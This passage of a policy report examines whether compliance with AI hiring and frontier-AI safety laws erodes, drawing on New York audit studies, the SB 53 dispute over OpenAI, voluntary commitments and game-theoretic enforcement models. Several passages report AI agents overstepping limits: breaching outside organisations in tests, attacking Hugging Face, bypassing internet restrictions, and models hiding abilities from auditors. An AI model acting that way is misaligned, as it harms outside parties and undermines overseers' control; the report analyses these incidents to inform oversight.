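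Few employers visibly complied at first. About two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for applicants.

Those figures, about 5% and 3%, are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. The law could therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided.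 The 18 reports would mean that half the covered employers had complied with the duty to publish if only 36 had covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

A report or notice may be missing for several reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, may legally send its notices by email, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have done an audit but kept the results private because it thought publishing them was risky. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't tell which of the others had broken the law.

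Employers with good results have more reason to publish them. American regulators often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Nearly all the audits in the student study reported results above that level. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a later and larger collection and found that 53% of audits had at least one result below 80%. Some employers were evidently willing to publish bad results, though most individual results could still be good because each audit contains many such comparisons.

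### Did employers stop publishing audits?

Gerchick and colleagues began searching for reports when the law took effect and had found 44 by early November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. Because this total includes reports from both years, and the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them, the increase from five companies to 44 reports doesn't show that compliance was improving. Only 31 organisations had posted the reports, some of them software vendors. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, although not all such software falls under the law.

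The best evidence on whether compliance erodes comes from employers that complied in the first year. An employer that keeps using a covered tool needs a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. If the employers behind the other 12 kept using their tools without a new audit, compliance lapsed after one year in nearly half of the cases. It would then have eroded even though the law hadn't changed and there was no sign of weaker enforcement.

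However, some of the 12 missing reports may not have been violations. An employer that published its first audit in December 2023 would still have had time to publish the next one when the search ended. Others may have stopped using the tool, or given its scores less weight so that the law no longer applied. Reports were also hard to find and sometimes disappeared. The researchers dropped one from their data because it vanished from a website before they could check it.

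Even if all 12 were violations, declining compliance would explain little of the overall pattern. Most employers in the student study had posted nothing within five months of the law taking effect, when uncertainty about enforcement should have been greatest. By contrast, websites cut their use of outside vendors within days of the GDPR deadline and brought them back later. If New York employers were breaking Local Law 144, most seem to have done so from the start.

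Employers can only partly blame a lack of time. The city passed the law in late 2021 and delayed it twice, but it didn't issue the final rules until April 2023, three months before they took effect. Employers also had little reason to expect to be caught. The city relied on complaints, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

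### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17.

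The figure of 17 counts potential violations among the 32 companies, and one company could have several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list several kinds of problem, including the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the way companies posted the results. An employer can therefore publish an audit and still not comply with the law.

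The department knew about all 32 companies because researchers had already found their audits, so it was checking the employers most likely to comply and leaving out those that had published nothing. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its method was very unlikely to find such evidence even if non-compliance was widespread. A random sample of employers would have been much more informative, especially if the department had asked each one which tools it used and how.

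The low number of complaints is not reassuring either, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The Comptroller's staff also concluded that the law allowed the department to investigate proactively but that it rarely had, whereas *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking that power.

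The department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

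In June 2026, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet. The department has since become more aggressive in other areas. In September it announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over the treatment of its workers. It also announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The law firm WilmerHale's late-November guide, *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), mentions Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but describes no case under it.

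Employers' response to a first fine would help explain why so few of them have published audits. If many posted audits soon afterwards, they had probably been using covered tools all along. A small increase would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that few employers used covered tools or that one fine didn't worry them.

### The first allegation under SB 53

California's SB 53 leaves less doubt about which companies it covers. The first public allegation of a violation depended instead on what one company had promised in its own safety framework.

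OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said this was the first launch it had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It applied the classification without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the classification also required OpenAI, under its own framework, to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The group said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the group is right, the release violated state law, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

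OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

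Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also questioned whether the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so the safeguards might have been necessary even under its own reading of the framework.

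If the Midas Project is right, the case is closer to non-compliance from the start than to decay, because it arose within weeks of the law taking effect. If OpenAI is right on both points, it complied. An intermediate possibility is that the safety report narrowed the framework's requirement instead of explaining it. That would be a change to the framework, and a court might have to decide whether a passage in a model's safety report satisfies SB 53's duty to publish and explain such changes.

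The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that later in February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was strengthening his office's in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme. His main public actions against OpenAI since then have concerned the Hugging Face attack: a formal investigation announced in August, the subpoena in September and the lawsuit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, but Bonta has not publicly resolved the February allegation.

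After the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. This was the second dispute about the same part of OpenAI's framework, which gives regulators a reason to examine it. But two disputes don't show that compliance has fallen. Showing that would require knowing how well OpenAI had followed the same requirement before.

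### Voluntary commitments

Companies made many safety promises before any law required them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project reports that companies tend not to keep such promises when they conflict with releasing a model. The group tracks changes to company policies and apparent violations of them. Its list helps identify individual failures, but it can't show how often companies keep their promises, because a company that quietly delays a release to finish a safety test may go unnoticed. The list will also tend to grow as companies publish more commitments for the group to check.

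*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies that had made promises to the US government from 2023 onwards, using the same questions for each. Based on what the companies had disclosed, the average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. A company might have good security and say little about it, so low scores don't always mean broken promises. The study also scored the companies only once, so it can't show whether they had done better before.

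At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Twenty companies had signed the commitments, so several appear to have failed to comply from the start by missing the deadline. For the companies that did publish, the count doesn't show whether compliance later declined, because a framework stays on a website whether or not anyone follows it.

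In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers score developers on 100 questions about how much they disclose, such as what data they used to train a model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. No law required most of these disclosures, so the index measures openness more than compliance.

Much of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to submit reports, and the average developer revealed new information relevant to about 17 of the 100 questions. This information became public, so transparency did improve, but because the researchers requested it.

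The later fall is also hard to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), added new questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The two lowest of the 13 companies, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14. Leaving out these two raises the average only to about 45, so they explain less than a third of the fall. Changes to the questions and the departure of some earlier participants may explain much of the rest. To measure decay, the researchers would have to compare the same companies on the same questions.

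### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic is a clearer example of a company changing its own rule. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

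As the title indicates, the aim was to avoid slowing down. The reason for such a condition is that a company that stops alone falls behind, and the public may be no safer if a rival continues with similar or weaker safeguards. But when several companies have models of similar ability, a significant lead will be rare, so the pledge would no longer apply when competition makes it hardest to keep. Still, Anthropic made the change openly, so critics and regulators could respond, which they could not do if a company quietly ignored its policy.

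Later that year, Anthropic nevertheless halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1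 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

No fine forced any of these pauses, and the pauses may have cost far more than a fine would have. Delaying one model for a week costs about $38 million by the earlier estimate, so a company that considered only the expected fine under SB 53 would not have paused.

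But OpenAI was under legal pressure of other kinds. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. They also demanded that it stop internal tests that prompted models to carry out complex cyberattacks until it could show that the tests could be run safely. OpenAI announced its two-week pause 15 days later. The letter may have had little to do with that decision, since the attack had already given the company strong reasons to act. But the threat of a lawsuit can influence a company before any court imposes a penalty.

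The pauses are weak evidence of lasting compliance because companies paused in response to incidents and decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run about three weeks before the incident on 20 September. The pauses do show that developers will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety when a failure is recent and public. It is harder to tell how the same companies would behave after several years without such a failure.

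## Would the same decay occur with AI safety rules?

Compliance faded among British drivers and European websites, but it lasted among American paper mills and in Europe's carbon market. Frontier developers resemble both groups. They can often break a rule unseen, as drunk drivers can, but they are few enough for a regulator to know each of them, as was true of the large paper mills in one American state. The AI safety laws are too new to show which similarity matters more. The best available guides are the conditions under which compliance faded or lasted elsewhere, and some models and one experiment that treat AI development as a race.

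### Pressure to go faster

Unlike a driver who stays sober, a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose ground to a rival. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this as a race with many rounds. Developers that skip precautions save money and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. They may also be found out in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round.

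In a short race, the chance of detection hardly matters. In one example, the race takes 100 rounds and the winner's prize is 10,000, or 100 per round, while ordinary revenue is 4 per round. An unsafe developer who was certain to be detected would lose at most that revenue. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, they end up skipping them unless the risk of disaster is above about 78%, although they would all be better off acting safely at any risk above 33%. Neither threshold depends on the chance of detection. In a very long race, the prize is too distant to dominate developers' decisions, and a high enough chance of detection keeps them acting safely.

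A developer that expects one company to win most of the market within a few years might therefore ignore a penalty that would deter it in a slower industry. But the penalty in this model is only one round's revenue. A penalty that made the developer lose its place in the race would deter it much more.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 players. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but found no difference.

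In exploratory analysis, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, which is the effect in the paper's title, but this result was only just statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. The evidence for copying a rival is therefore stronger.

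The game had no regulator, and its players were not companies. If developers behave similarly, one company's lapse could spread to others, but only if they find out about it. Developers can see when a rival releases a model but not how thoroughly the rival tested it, so they may have to guess from how quickly it was released.

However, competition alone doesn't explain why compliance would decay. A developer that complied when the law took effect was already in a race, so the same competitive pressure gives it no new reason to stop complying. Compliance would decay if the race became closer or if a company that had been ahead fell behind. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes accept delay even during a race, at least after a serious incident.

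### Costs that return with every model

Many drivers probably found it easy to obey a handheld phone ban once they had bought a headset. Safety testing is more like running a scrubber, because the developer pays for it again with each new model. The main cost may be delay, which was about $38 million a week in the earlier example. A developer that releases four major models a year would have 20 chances in five years to save that money by cutting a test short.

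Some of the work of complying gets easier with practice, because testing software, trained staff and written procedures carry over from one model to the next. A developer that automates its tests may also finish them sooner, in which case skipping them would save less time each year. But more capable models need harder tests. A hacking exercise that challenged last year's model may be little use for testing one that solves it in minutes. Compliance becomes easier to sustain only if testing methods improve faster than new models make them obsolete.

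### Rules that developers write themselves

A frontier developer can loosen its own safety framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas British drivers could not raise the alcohol limit when they found it inconvenient.

California's law may also encourage vague promises. A company that promises to test every model for 30 days breaks the law if it stops after 20, but a company that promises "appropriate" testing could probably stop after 20 days without breaking it. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to suggest vaguer wording each time it revises its framework. This is an inference from the incentives, and no one has measured whether it is happening.

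There is still a case for letting developers set their own terms. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes race models in which punishing all unsafe conduct also discourages beneficial innovation. In these models, punishing only developers that break a voluntary commitment greatly reduces unsafe conduct without this side effect. California's law resembles the second approach, although it requires large developers to make some commitments. It also requires them to publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, so outsiders can spot a weaker framework more easily than a skipped test. Yet a developer loses little by openly weakening its framework if nobody objects.

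### What developers and regulators learn

Developers can only guess how strictly officials will enforce a new law. If they expect stricter enforcement than they get, the learning model predicts that their compliance will fall over time. Large developers may learn faster than drivers did, because their lawyers will notice how often officials question a report or bring a case.

Compliance could erode more slowly among AI developers because there are only a handful of them, which makes a single fine much more persuasive than in a large industry. In the earlier example, a firm learned that a regulator had fined one of 50 other firms and lowered its estimate of the risk to about 4%, because the other 49 had apparently escaped. With only five other firms, the same reasoning gives 3/26, or about 12%, which is enough to make the firm comply.

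Regulators also respond to what they find. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who copy whichever of their peers are doing best. In the basic version, regulators never enforce the rules because enforcement is costly. If the government rewards them for catching unsafe developers, compliance can rise and fall in a cycle.

The numbers in one simulation imply that more developers become safe when over a third of regulators enforce the rules, and that more regulators enforce them when over a third of developers are unsafe. Once most developers comply, regulators have too few violators to catch, so they stop looking. Unsafe development then returns, followed by enforcement. As in the model of drug companies, enforcement weakens before compliance does.

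Users can break this cycle if they avoid AI products whenever the regulator has a poor reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people use AI, so this gives them a reason to keep enforcing. It works when enforcement costs 0.5 and the funding is worth 4, but not when enforcement costs 5. Real officials receive a salary whether or not they catch anyone, which makes the cycle less likely. However, legislators might produce a similar cycle by cutting the budget of an office that reports few violations.

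### Who else might keep developers compliant

Regulators can watch a few large developers closely, but that helps only if they can recognise a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The auditor has a 32% chance (8/20 × 0.8) of catching a particular fault in one annual audit and about a 69% chance over three.

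An AI auditor might inspect everything but recognise only 20% of the faults, because methods for testing advanced models are immature. The chance of catching a given fault would then be 20% in one year and 49% over three. The three-year figure is optimistic because it assumes each audit is independent of the others. An auditor who doesn't know how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities will probably miss the same fault every year.

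Employees can see much more than outsiders can. To hide a skipped test, a developer may need everyone who expected to run it to stay silent, whereas a power plant can leave its scrubber off with only a few operators knowing. This may be the most important difference between AI companies and the polluters described earlier. But staff might stay silent if they own shares, and those who care most about safety might resign, leaving fewer people willing to object. If standards slip gradually, newer employees may not realise that testing used to be more thorough.

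Customers could also punish unsafe developers by leaving. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who choose whether to check a product, at some cost to themselves. Suppose each user would buy a product ten times and pay 10 each time. Making it safe costs the developer 2 per sale, and the government imposes a penalty of 1 per unsafe sale.

Suppose a safe developer earns 80 from each user. An unsafe one earns 90 from a user who never checks whether the product is safe, but only 9 from one who checks after the first purchase and leaves. Safe development earns more as long as at least one user in eight checks. But when every product is safe, users gain nothing by checking, so they may gradually stop. Once fewer than one in eight still checks, unsafe development earns more, and compliance erodes even though the penalty hasn't changed.

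Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be both safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users still check occasionally. In the example, a penalty above 2 would deter developers even if no users checked. For catastrophic risks, customers are a weaker safeguard than the model suggests. They can tell whether a chatbot gives useful answers, but most can't tell if its developer properly tested whether it would help someone with biological weapons. A large corporate customer could ask for proof, though it might care more about its own data than about risks to the public.

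Courts and insurers would matter more if developers expected to pay for the harm they caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. An insurer that expects to cover such damages has a reason to check a developer's precautions and charge more for poor ones. However, the paper also notes that courts may find it hard to establish who caused a harm that arises when many AI systems interact. And no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent them. Pressure from investors may not be enough to correct this. In Europe's carbon market, publishing violators' names worked no better on listed companies than on others.

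The prospect of a stricter law after a scandal might also discourage violations. Suppose one developer could spend 80 on a precaution to prevent a scandal that would lead to new rules costing the industry 500. In an industry of five equal companies, its share of the new costs would be 100, so the precaution is worthwhile. In an industry of 50, its share would be only 10. Frontier AI is closer to the five-company case. But developers may hope for a weaker law, and their fear of a scandal probably fades the longer they go without one.

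Some managers want the rules to work and may comply without much threat, as may managers who get satisfaction from obeying. But new leaders can replace them, and a manager who cares about safety may decide that the company's judgement is better than the rule. The company could then break the rule while its managers believed they were acting responsibly.

### Which duties would fade first

The earlier cases of motorcycle helmets and smokestack sensors suggest that compliance is most likely to last where outsiders can check it. The table applies this pattern to AI developers, so its entries are inferences from other industries, not records of what developers have done.

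| Duty | What outsiders can check | Where decay would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and model reports | Whether a document exists and when it appeared | Vaguer promises and fewer details |
| Testing thoroughly and following the framework | Very little without internal records | Shorter tests and more generous readings of the results |
| Reporting incidents | Incidents that affect someone outside the company | Late reports and a narrower idea of what counts as an incident |

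Developers will probably keep publishing documents even if the rest of their compliance declines. New York City's department missed most of the problems in published audits of hiring software. A regulator that mainly checks whether a document exists could miss the decline entirely.

Requiring developers to publish descriptions of their safety tests limits this decay somewhat. A developer must then either run some tests or lie, and a lie risks a separate penalty and exposure by its own staff. Testing is therefore more likely to become less thorough than to stop. Researchers could look for this by comparing a company's reports over several years, counting the days spent on testing, the outside experts involved and the tests repeated after the final changes to a model.

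### When everyone obeys and safety still falls

A rule can also fail without any violations if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

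In a simple version, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and its cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the total is 1. Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a total of at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to provide all 0.9, since the specialist would still make a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while safety falls from 1 to 0.9. If the regulator also requires the developer to add 0.5, safety returns to 1.

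The paper assumes strict penalties, so everyone obeys and compliance can't decay. But decay would make the problem worse. If the specialist later stopped obeying, it would add only the 0.5 of safety that is profitable for it. Until the developer responded, total safety would be 0.5, half its level before the rule. The American frontier laws avoid this problem by regulating developers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about minimum standards. Its model has one developer and several competing businesses that use the developer's product. The developer may spend too little on safety because it can't charge these customers for the full benefit. A minimum standard for either the developer or its customers never reduces their combined investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes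 the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's model can't show decay either, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers problems such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, where the agency soon suffers for its mistakes. Businesses have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

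### Larger penalties and tougher treatment of repeat violators

The simplest remedy for small fines is to raise them, for example to the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover. But the field evidence comes from much smaller changes, such as the slightly larger fines that barely affected paper mills. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, replacing California's $1 million maximum with the EU's would raise the maximum for a single violation 1,200-fold. That increase is far too large to predict its effect from those studies.

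Larger fines may also lead regulators to inspect less. Suppose a developer saves 10 by skipping a test and the fine is 100, so a 10% chance of an audit is just enough to deter it. If an audit costs the regulator 2 and catching a violation is worth 20, the regulator audits only when it expects at least 10% of developers to violate. In equilibrium, the regulator audits 10% of the time and 10% of developers violate. Doubling the fine halves the audit rate but leaves the violation rate at 10%.

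Economists call this the paradox of penalties. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), higher punishments in laboratory experiments reduced inspections as expected, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A legislature could also avoid the problem by fixing the number of audits, as Illinois has by requiring one a year.

Turnover-based fines can still fall heavily on smaller companies. The EU's maximum is never below €15 million, which is 15% of annual turnover for a company that takes in €100 million a year. A fine large enough to threaten a company also gives it more reason to hide a violation, as may have happened at smaller plants in Europe's carbon market.

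There is better evidence for escalation against repeat violators. When Florida treated the worst air polluters more harshly, compliance improved even among plants with clean records. AI regulators could copy this by adding audits and shortening deadlines as well as raising fines. But they have to catch a developer once before they can treat it as a repeat violator. If they find one violation per company every ten years, the threat of escalation will seem remote. Mistakes would also be harmful in such a small industry, because extra scrutiny of an innocent developer would help its rivals.

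Regulators could make up for small fines by publicising an early case. One fine improved compliance at paper mills across a state, and every frontier developer would hear of a case against another. The effect on the mills faded, so regulators would need further cases. They might be tempted to start with an easy one, such as a missing document, but that could teach developers to perfect their paperwork without changing their testing. Losing a more ambitious case could be worse, since it would show every developer how to defend itself.

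### Audits and conditions on release

Unannounced audits would make it harder for developers to follow the rules only when they expect a visit. Rotation made sense for Chinese inspectors because they had too many plants to watch at once. A regulator overseeing a few large developers could audit all of them and vary the timing. An auditor could also ask for records from earlier months. Unlike a power plant, which can turn on its scrubber when inspectors arrive, a developer can't go back and run a test that it skipped before releasing a model.

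How auditors are paid may matter as much as when they visit. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that governments license to oversee AI companies. A good regulator detects unsafe conduct 60% of the time and bears a cost of 1 unit, while a poor one detects nothing and bears no cost. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide how to behave.

In this model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep companies safe. Once a regulator invests in good detection, companies behave well, so the regulator earns no bounties and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator with good detection would still have no unsafe companies to catch.

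Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator 1.2 unless the government discovers that it missed a violation. A good regulator then earns 0.2 after paying for detection, as long as its companies behave. A poor one earns nothing, because it loses its payment when companies take advantage of it. This makes good detection worthwhile, but compliance can still decay. If companies become safe out of habit and no longer check which kind of regulator they face, a poor regulator keeps the full 1.2. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and unsafe conduct can return.

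The proposal also relies on the government to find what the private regulators missed. This suggests that officials in Illinois, where developers hire their own auditors, should repeat some audits themselves and penalise auditors who overlooked serious problems.

Audits have drawbacks. They burden smaller companies more, since a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.0025% for one that earns $40 billion. Outside auditors also need access to valuable models, which creates another opportunity for theft. Audits may also come too late. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that reviewing conduct afterwards becomes ineffective when AI systems act on their own. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mainly about businesses that use such systems, but a developer testing autonomous agents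 faces the same problem.

Regulators could also learn more from developers by punishing them less for violations they report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce or remove the penalty when a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Safe harbours can exclude serious violations and companies that act in bad faith. The incentive to report is the same as in the earlier model of factories that report broken equipment, and it would also weaken as developers learned that detection was rare.

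The last option is to let a developer release a model only after showing that it completed the required tests. Reed and colleagues note that regulators tend to treat self-driving vehicles this way, with testing and certification before use. A release condition reverses the incentive to save time, because a developer that skips a test can't release its model. The model of private regulators supports this kind of penalty. When a developer caught acting unsafely has to slow to half the speed of a safe one, and the chance of detection is 60%, the penalty deters much of the unsafe conduct that small fines would not.

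That support is theoretical, and in the same model, regulators who are too strict slow down developers even when the risks are low and society would benefit from faster progress. Small companies may find a long approval process harder to afford than large ones do. Officials under pressure to avoid delays could also approve a complete set of documents without examining the tests, which would produce compliance only on paper. A condition that applies only at release doesn't cover AI models that are still inside the company, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing.
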